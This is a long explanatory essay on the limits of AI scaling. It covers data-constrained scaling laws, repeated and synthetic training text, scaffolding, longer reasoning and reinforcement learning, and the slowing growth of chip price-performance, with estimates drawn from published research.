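The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new. Lovelace and colleagues extended it to the case where a model reads U distinct tokens R times. In its simplest form, their version is

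L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The last term is a penalty for repetition, and P is another fitted constant. With a single pass, R is 1 and the penalty is zero. A more accurate version replaces this term with P(R − 1)^δ(N/U^γ)^κ, so that the penalty can grow faster than linearly with the number of repetitions.

Repetition helps at first because a network changes only slightly in response to each token, so one reading leaves much of the text's content unlearned. A second pass doubles the number of tokens processed, but the next doubling takes two more passes and the one after that takes four, so each extra pass contributes less. The network also starts to memorise passages, including accidental details that appear nowhere else. Its predictions of the training text keep improving while its predictions of new text get worse, a problem called overfitting. The penalty depends on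 N/U because larger networks can memorise more and smaller datasets are easier to memorise.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, trained on up to 6 billion distinct tokens. They then tested it with a budget of 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For that budget, the Chinchilla formula gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, while the new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger network reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

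It is unclear how many repetitions would be useful at commercial scale. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested that a dataset of trillions of tokens already contains the same facts many times in different words, so repeating it might help less than repeating a small one. Another reply pointed out that some things appear only rarely even in huge datasets, and a model still benefits from training on those again. Nesov added that the alternative to repeating good text may be using worse text. In one experiment he cites, training on the better half of a dataset twice gave better results than training on all of it once.

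### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They first tuned weight decay, a standard defence against overfitting. Weight decay shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step, so the network keeps mainly what the text repeatedly reinforces. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, larger networks kept improving where the standard recipe had begun to overfit.

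They also trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Separately trained networks can learn different features of the same data, so their average can predict better than any one of them. They estimated that combining repetition, strong weight decay, larger networks and ensembling would match the loss of the standard recipe trained on 5.17 times as much text. This estimate is an extrapolation to an infinite number of infinitely large networks. The best ensemble they trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text.

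Ensembles take a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute by distillation, training a single small network on the original text mixed with text from an ensemble of eight. The small network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

The penalty formula implied that extra compute could eventually make models worse. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) noticed that, for 100 million tokens, the predicted loss reached its minimum at only 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. They traced part of the problem to earlier researchers' practice of keeping weight decay fixed. They fitted rules for raising weight decay with network size and the number of passes over the data, and added a term to the formula for the number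 of networks in an ensemble. In that term, M networks capture roughly 1 − 1/M of the possible gain from ensembling, so two networks provide half and five provide 80%.

The older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much, at which point the loss was still falling. Better weight decay alone only delayed the rise in loss, and ensembling was needed to keep the loss falling across the whole range tested.

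Other techniques add smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ordinary text and on copies with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. They also found that the original Chinchilla formula fits badly when text is scarce, because having too little text hurts larger networks more. Researchers have not yet settled on a formula for this situation.

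All of these experiments are tiny. DeepSeek's dataset for V4-Pro was 165,000 times larger than the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues used, and Baron and colleagues' largest compute budget was a millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but that is only eight times as many. For their most practical test, they started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained. An ensemble trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

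### How long a 5.17× gain lasts

If training compute grows 4× a year, the square-root rule implies that the need for text doubles every year. A method that makes a stock of text as useful as one 5.17 times larger then covers log₂(5.17) = 2.4 years of growth in that need. The next table applies the same calculation to the other gains, and to the case where spending has stopped rising and compute grows only as fast as price-performance.

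| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Years covered if compute grows 4× a year | Years covered if compute grows 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens | 1.3× | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Strong weight decay and larger networks (extrapolated) | 2.29× | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Best ensemble actually trained | 3.75× | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| All of Kim and colleagues' methods (extrapolated) | 5.17× | 2.4 | 9.8 |

The last column shows that a limit on spending makes the shortage of text less urgent, so the effects of the two limits do not simply add together. If compute grows only 1.4× a year, the need for text grows 18% a year, which leaves much more time to improve training methods.

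But developers could not get the full gain as soon as text ran out. By a rough calculation, the best ensemble used about 10,000 times the compute that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would assign to 200 million tokens. At 4× a year, compute takes almost seven years to grow that much. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a second network becomes worthwhile for 100 trillion tokens at about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, although this extrapolates from datasets of at most 400 million tokens. Developers who ran short of text before they had that much compute would get more from repetition, stronger weight decay and larger networks than from a second network.

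### Private data, images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of text that search engines cannot reach. Using all of it would postpone a shortage by about a year and a half, but they considered such use unlikely because it would violate users' privacy, competing companies own the data, and most of the text is probably of lower quality than ordinary web pages.

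They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That cost looked absurd in 2024, but it is now less than the combined capital spending of the four largest cloud companies. Text typed at that speed would probably not be worth the money, though.

The web's images and videos amount to about 1,650 trillion tokens, if one image or one second of video counts as 30. That is roughly three times the raw text on the indexed web, and adding it would cover about two years of doubling. The conversion is generous because it assumes that a second of video is as useful for training a language model as 24 words of text. But *Kimi K2.5* (2026) provides some evidence that the types of data complement each other. Moonshot AI trained the model on about 15 trillion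 tokens of mixed text and images and found that training on both together improved its abilities in each. Introducing images early and in a low proportion worked better, so images supplemented the text without replacing much of it.

Private data and video are also one-time inputs. They would raise the ceiling, but training datasets that kept doubling would soon reach it again.

### Synthetic text and automatic checking

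Developers can also generate text with AI models. More chips let them generate more text, so a limit on data becomes a limit on compute. Generating a token with a network takes about a third as many FLOP as training a network of the same size on that token. Models can already generate enough text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

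Generated text may teach a model little that is new. If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, rare words and ideas can disappear and the output becomes more uniform, known as model collapse. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated pages from V4's training data to reduce this risk, but did not report how much harm the pages would have done.

*K2-Horizon* provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of synthetic text. Its developers generated about 10 trillion tokens for the first stage of training, including worked solutions to mathematical problems, explanations of computer code and rewritten documents. Compared with four other open models released at about the same time, their largest model came first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step tasks using software tools, but did less well on expert-level science. The result shows that synthetic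 text can make up a large part of a competitive model's training data, but not that it can replace human writing. The team chose its mixture of data by predicting how each option would perform at full scale, and the best option still relied heavily on web pages.

A developer at the frontier also has no stronger model to learn from, but experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that text from a model of the same size can still help. The researchers generated text with a 300-million-parameter network, then trained a new network of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens of human text. The new network outperformed the first. They attribute avoiding collapse to keeping the human text in the mixture. The generated text contained no outside information, so the gain came from using the same human text more effectively.

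Training on tasks that software can check does bring in outside information. Software can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or run a program to see whether it passes its tests. A developer can therefore generate many attempts and train the model to favour those that succeed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way by playing against itself, and *K2-Horizon* used automatic scoring to train models for web search, office work and scientific reasoning. In 2025 Nesov doubted that such training created new abilities rather than bringing out what a model had already learned from text.

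The supply of attempts grows with compute, but someone still has to provide the tasks and a reliable way to score them. Scoring is easier for a program with a test suite than for a legal argument or a business plan, where developers still depend on human judgement or on other models' imperfect imitations of it.

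## Scaffolding, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Developers can improve a model a good deal after pretraining without new text. They can add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. They can also let the model use more computation for each answer, or train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. New products usually combine all of these, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

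### Scaffolding

On its own, a language model only produces text. A scaffold carries out the actions that the text describes, such as searching the web or running a program, and feeds the results back to the model. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and can try again.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques of this kind by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C FLOP performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ FLOP does without it, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

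| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10× |
| An agent that tries, evaluates and retries | Over 10 | None | About 80× |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. If training compute grows 4× a year, a gain of 20 equals a little over two years of growth. But more pretraining helps with most tasks, while a calculator helps with arithmetic and does little for translation. The gains may not multiply when techniques are combined, because two techniques can correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and were not highly confident in any single estimate.

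By 2026, refining the scaffold seemed to add much less to strong models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products with simple scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than the simple scaffold did in 50.7% of samples. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

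*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several coding scaffolds running the same models and found that the choice of scaffold affected token use far more than the share of tasks solved. The share solved differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

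Both comparisons are between working scaffolds. A model with no scaffold could not edit files or run tests, so scaffolding still provides its original gain, but developers can't get that gain a second time. Training also makes elaborate scaffolds less necessary. The Chinese company Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that training its models in many different scaffolds and on varied tasks helped them generalise. Each new tool can still provide a one-time gain by making new kinds of work possible.

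### More computation per answer

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it generates. Writing out intermediate steps therefore lets it do more computation before it answers, and use each step as input to the next. It can also correct mistakes in earlier steps. Another approach is to generate many separate answers and pick one, which works best when software can check whether an answer is correct.

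Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the computation used per answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord examined graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length. o1's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computation per answer. Ord found similar slopes for other models and tests, though some levelled off below 80%.

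Reasoning models also receive extra training, so longer answers account for only part of their advantage. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with their probable predecessors and found a compute-equivalent gain of around 10 on mathematics and science tests, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's models, the training and the longer answers contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of just over three. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement. These estimates are rough, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a predecessor.

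The drawback is that users or developers pay for longer answers every time. Ord points out that early reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than their predecessors, but producing their best results took about 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5–10× a year. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a 5.2× fall per year.

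At those rates, an answer that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two to three years. But the cost falls because of cheaper chips, smaller models and better methods, so adding this decline to gains in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency would count the same progress twice. Epoch AI also warns that the trend may partly reflect small models doing unusually well on benchmarks.

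How far developers can extend reasoning depends on how many people want it. A developer can use 10,000 times the usual amount of computation on one valuable question without buying more chips. But to give every user 100 times as much computation per answer, it needs 100 times as much computing capacity or much more efficient models.

### Why reinforcement learning takes so much compute

At each step of training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi had the model attempt 1,568 problems 16 times each. Software, including other AI models, graded the roughly 25,000 attempts, and training favoured the successful ones. When all 16 attempts at a problem succeeded or all failed, Xiaomi discarded them because they didn't indicate what to change. This kind of training therefore works on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

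The attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens each. For the larger model, generating them accounted for 43.8% of the cost, adjusting the parameters for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. In pretraining, a network learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning a very long attempt may yield little more than a pass or a fail. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

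Ord estimated from OpenAI's graphs that raising a score on AIME from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or 100 times as much computation per answer. He combined this with other researchers' estimates to guess that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. The original graphs had no numbers on their compute axes, contained few points and covered a period when OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently. In smaller experiments by other researchers, each tenfold increase in compute improved results more than twice as much with one training method as with another. But Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, using more computation per answer is often the cheaper way to improve its results.

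### The catch-up with pretraining

Despite these poor returns, developers could at first improve models cheaply with reinforcement learning because they were spending so little on it. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. In an earlier essay, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord observed that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute 10-fold or 100-fold before they doubled total training compute.

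If reinforcement learning makes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can do 50 times as much of it on the same budget by raising its share to 50%, which cuts pretraining by about half. Raising the share beyond 50% can at most double the amount of reinforcement learning.

Compute for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total training compute while its share of the total is rising. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written in May 2025, noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, which had come out four months earlier. At that pace it would grow 1,000-fold in a year, while total training compute grew about 4×. Its share would rise from 1% to 50% in eight and a half months, during which reinforcement learning compute would grow about 130-fold. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

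Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year, but could not say exactly when because the starting point was uncertain. DeepSeek probably used about 20% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1 as on pretraining, while Nvidia used less than 1% for a model with similar scores. Nvidia's model learned from reasoning that R1 generated, so it may have needed less reinforcement learning.

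Ord shows that scaling up reinforcement learning adds much more to total training compute once it has caught up with pretraining. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9%. If the two are already equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from two units to eleven. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equality in July 2025. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one or two more large increases would exhaust the gains available for little extra total compute.

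*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the leading developers were still focused on scaling up reinforcement learning in early 2026. Xiaomi's figures allow a rough estimate of its share of training cost by autumn. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million. Pretraining used 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $11 million at 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. On this estimate, reinforcement learning made up about a fifth of the combined cost, and its share could grow only 2.5-fold before reaching half.

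The best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning may be less than half. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for small models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the budget was small, more reinforcement learning could not make up for a weaker pretrained model. In the simplified mathematical setting of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises with the budget at first and then falls. Neither result transfers directly to frontier models, but both suggest that developers would not keep raising the share indefinitely.

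Reinforcement learning may need expensive experiments as well as a supply of suitable problems. Epoch AI warned that testing which problems and scoring methods work could cost far more than the main training run.

Once the share settles, further growth has to come from a larger total. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It is working with SpaceX's AI division to train a much larger next model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute.

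### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining, its gains should stop once the model uses those abilities reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

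Which of two models solves more problems can depend on how many attempts they get. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the version trained by reinforcement learning solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the trained version averages 45% and the pretrained one 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained version still solves only one.

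Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. In one training run, success on a single attempt increased from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Distillation from a stronger model increased the share solved at any number of attempts.

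According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the crossover came between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Changing the training method barely moved it, and more training lowered it. Nesov therefore suggested that the pretrained model's score at the crossover might limit the score of even a much more thoroughly trained version. He also cited an experiment in which training on only 1,000 examples of worked reasoning brought a model close to models trained with reinforcement learning, which is easier to explain if the model already had the ability.

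*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that, when answers are numbers, a high pass@k score over many attempts may reflect chance more than reasoning. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and the trained models stayed ahead of the base models at every number of attempts.

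Guessing probably does not explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues checked the pretrained model's reasoning by hand on 25 hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a better explanation, based on following individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the pretrained version had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. When the researchers restricted which problems could change the model, it solved more than the pretrained version on difficult tests, even with 256 attempts.

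*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts, after models received a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of their ability. These gains are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the guidance adds outside knowledge, much as distillation does.

The distinction between creating an ability and bringing it out also matters less for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete it about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now do a task that it was very unlikely to complete before in any practical number of attempts.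 Epoch AI similarly argues that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that they could not do before, no matter how much computation they used per answer.

### Evidence against a low ceiling

In 2025 Nesov could find no public evidence that reinforcement learning remained useful beyond a modest amount of training. *MiMo-V2.6* now provides some evidence. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. These scores are averages over three attempts, so they do not show how well the pretrained models would have done with hundreds of attempts.

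AI systems also solved open mathematical problems in 2026. In November, a system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing theory. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

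These proofs do not show where the ability came from, and larger models, scaffolding and long runs may all have contributed. If reinforcement learning created the ability, pretraining does not set the limit. If it only brought the ability out, pretrained models already had enough ability to prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades. Either way, the limit is far higher than tests on small models suggested, at least where software can check the answer. Progress could still be much slower in areas such as creative writing, where Epoch AI found that reasoning models barely improved on one benchmark.

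If there is a ceiling, it probably also rises with the quality of the pretrained model. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) reports that lowering the pretraining loss of Cursor's model improved its results after reinforcement learning.

### Growth after the catch-up

The gains from basic tools, the initial move from immediate answers to long reasoning, and the rise in reinforcement learning's share of training compute were mostly one-time. Reasoning can still get longer as computation gets cheaper and models become more efficient, and reinforcement learning can still grow with total training compute.

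That growth would be much slower than during the catch-up. In the example above, reinforcement learning compute grew 130-fold in eight and a half months. The next 130-fold increase would take three and a half years if total training compute kept growing 4× a year. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only 1.4× a year, it would take more than 14 years. Better training methods could get more from each FLOP and shorten that time, but that would be a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

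By Ord's conversion, a 130-fold increase in reinforcement learning is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, which takes a little over a year at 4× annual growth. The conversion is an educated guess, and better methods may have made reinforcement learning more valuable since. But any trend in capabilities that starts in late 2024 includes this one-time gain, so extending the trend would overstate later progress unless another source of gains replaced it.

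## Cheaper computation and Moore's law

Forecasts usually assume that price-performance will keep growing at about 1.4× a year after AI budgets stop rising. Chip makers have kept up similar rates for decades, but they did so by employing more and more researchers, and some of their methods can work only once.

### The current rate

Epoch AI's dashboard shows performance per dollar growing 1.49× a year, higher than the 1.39× that *Slowdown After 2028* cited in 2025. The new rate comes from only three years of chip sales, but a comparison over nine years gives the same result. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip from 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, an increase of 1.49× a year.

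These figures use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Real programs run more slowly, often because data arrives from memory too late to keep the processor busy. In a comparison by Shekhar Borkar of the chip company Qualcomm, reported in the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, large supercomputers reached about 72% of their peak speed on a benchmark that consists mostly of arithmetic, but only 2.3% on one that moves much more data. Training a neural network is closer to the first case, but if memory improves more slowly than processors, useful performance per dollar will still grow more slowly than peak performance per dollar.

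Memory also became scarce and more expensive in 2026, partly because AI chips need so much of it. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and gives most chips a single fixed price, so it does not include this increase. If memory makes up a fifth of a computing system's cost, doubling the price of memory raises that cost by 20%, which cancels five to six months of progress at 1.49× a year. Such an increase should reverse when manufacturers expand supply, but new chip factories take years to build.

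### Density, design, precision and margins

Performance per dollar can rise because transistors get smaller, chip designs improve, calculations use fewer digits, or sellers accept less profit. These changes arrive together in each new generation of chips, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to past gains. It is easier to estimate how much each could still contribute.

Manufacturers can fit more transistors on the same area of silicon by making them smaller. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates narrows from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If the spacing shrank equally in both directions, transistor density would rise only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a year. Ho and colleagues consider the roadmap pessimistic, and manufacturers can also stack chips.

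Better designs devote more of the chip to useful arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplying circuit would need. Many of the extra transistors control the calculation or support other number formats. A more specialised chip could omit some of them, but it would run fewer kinds of program and could gain at most about tenfold this way.

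Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Halving it lets the same hardware perform about twice as many operations. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits, so this gain comes on top of its 1.49× estimate. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that a SoftBank supercomputer ran a standard benchmark 24 times as fast when it could do part of the work below 64-bit precision, using mathematical techniques that preserve accuracy.

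AI developers have already had much of this gain, since neural networks can be trained with imprecise arithmetic, using 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Moving from 16 bits to 4 would allow about four times as many operations. The gain could approach 16-fold if the resources needed for a multiplication fall with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume for an ideal chip. Precision cannot fall below one bit, and training may become unreliable well before that.

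A lower profit margin gives buyers more computation per dollar without any technical progress. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a large H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, including networking and buildings. Even if profit made up 90% of the price of the servers, eliminating it would cut the system's total cost by only 62%. That equals just under three years of progress if computation per dollar grows 1.4× a year.

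Some buyers already avoid most of this margin. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI prices them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. At that price, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. An outside customer would probably pay more for the chip than Google does. Google itself has little margin left to eliminate.

| Source of gain | Possible further gain | Years of growth at 1.4× |
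|---|---|---|
| Closer transistor spacing by 2037 | 1.6× | 1.4 |
| Less overhead in chip design | Up to 10× | Up to 7 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 4–16× | 4–8 |
| No profit on servers | Up to 2.6× | Up to 3 |

The rows overlap, so their years cannot simply be added together. The table also leaves out improvements nobody has thought of yet. The commenter who made the calculation about margins warned against treating particular gains as one-time, because Moore's law was probably largely a series of such gains.

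### Moore's law and the number of researchers

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Moore's law is the expectation that this number will keep doubling about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace for decades, but each doubling took more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

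They break growth down into

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If transistor density keeps growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. An 18-fold rise over about 45 years is an increase of roughly 6.5% a year.

Keeping up the doublings in chip density has required a growing research effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the idea that this makes progress "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip has more than 30 million times its original density, so one more doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and it should not be surprising that this takes more people. But this objection is about what to call the pattern, and it doesn't change a forecast in percentage terms.

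That matters if AI spending levels off, because chip companies pay for research out of what they sell. Suppose the number of researchers stops growing, and that productivity depends on how far the technology has already advanced. Productivity then continues to fall, but more slowly as progress itself slows. Fitting this relationship to the historical figures gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + 0.065t)

where g₀ is the logarithmic growth rate when hiring stops and g(t) is the rate t years later. If price-performance behaves like density, growth of 1.4× a year slows to about 1.29× after five years and 1.23× after ten. Over the whole decade, a dollar's worth of computation grows 13-fold instead of 29-fold.

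This is a rough calculation, since price-performance also depends on design, precision and margins. It may overstate what a flat budget can buy, because rising salaries would reduce the number of researchers it can pay for. But it implies a gradual decline, in which AI developers with flat budgets would still benefit from cheaper chips for many years.

The steady growth of price-performance has therefore depended partly on the chip industry's research effort growing faster than the economy. If research effort grows 6.5% a year and the economy grows 3%, research's share of the economy doubles about every 20 years. That share cannot rise forever, but it grows far more slowly than AI spending.

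### Supercomputers after 2013

Growth in supercomputer performance has slowed. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. According to Erich Strohmaier, one of its compilers, the combined performance of the 500 machines grew about 80% a year until 2013 and about 40% a year afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, the later pace is 57% of the earlier one.

The Next Platform reports that Strohmaier attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors could switch faster without the chip using more power. Between about 2005 and 2007, transistors became so small that leaking current caused chips to overheat, and clock speeds stopped rising. Manufacturers put more processing cores on each chip instead. Doubling the clock speed reliably makes a program run twice as fast, but doubling the number of cores usually speeds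 it up by less, because parts of the program have to run in sequence.

The slowest machines on the list began to fall behind the trend in 2008, but the combined total did not do so until 2013. Strohmaier attributes the delay to differences in how customers buy. Companies, which own many of the smaller machines, bought less when new hardware offered poorer value. Government laboratories, which own most of the largest ones, have fairly stable budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and then bought bigger machines. This hid the slowdown for a while. The average age of a machine on the list rose from 7.6 months to more than 15, where it seems to have settled by 2019. Switching to graphics chips may also have offset some of the slowdown, but a laboratory can make that switch only once.

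Dennard scaling is probably not the whole explanation. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found no definitive cause but named electricity as another possible factor. The highest power draw of any machine had risen almost ninefold in ten years, and a laboratory that reaches the limit of its building's power supply must expand it or wait for more efficient chips. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggests that some buyers delayed spending to wait for the first exascale machines, which perform a billion billion operations per second. But it notes that the slowdown began in 2008, so waiting cannot explain all of it.

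Performance at the top of the list still grew about 1.4× a year with fairly stable budgets. This is encouraging for AI because it is close to the rate that forecasters assume after spending levels off, although some of the growth may have come from drawing more power and keeping machines for longer. Extrapolating such trends is risky, however, because growth had been steady for two decades before a change in the underlying physics nearly halved it.

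By 2026 the TOP500 list had become a less reliable guide to chip technology. Its combined performance rose from 14.99 exaflops in November 2025 to 18.74 in June 2026, according to TOP500. One new Chinese machine, LineShine, contributed 2.2 exaflops. The Chinese-language report *All-CPU architecture: China's LineShine remains the world's top supercomputer* (Weng, 2026) gives a total of 19.57 exaflops for November 2026, only 4.4% more than in June and 31% more than a year earlier. Only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

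Chips were still improving. Weng reports that the list's organisers see more and more new hardware going into large AI clusters, most of which are not on the list. Scientific computing may have got less of this hardware because AI companies were willing to spend more.

### Electricity and physical limits

The cost of electricity limits how much cheaper computation can become through lower chip prices alone. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and that running it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. If the chip were free but no more energy-efficient, the same total of roughly $33,000 would buy only 11 times as much computation.

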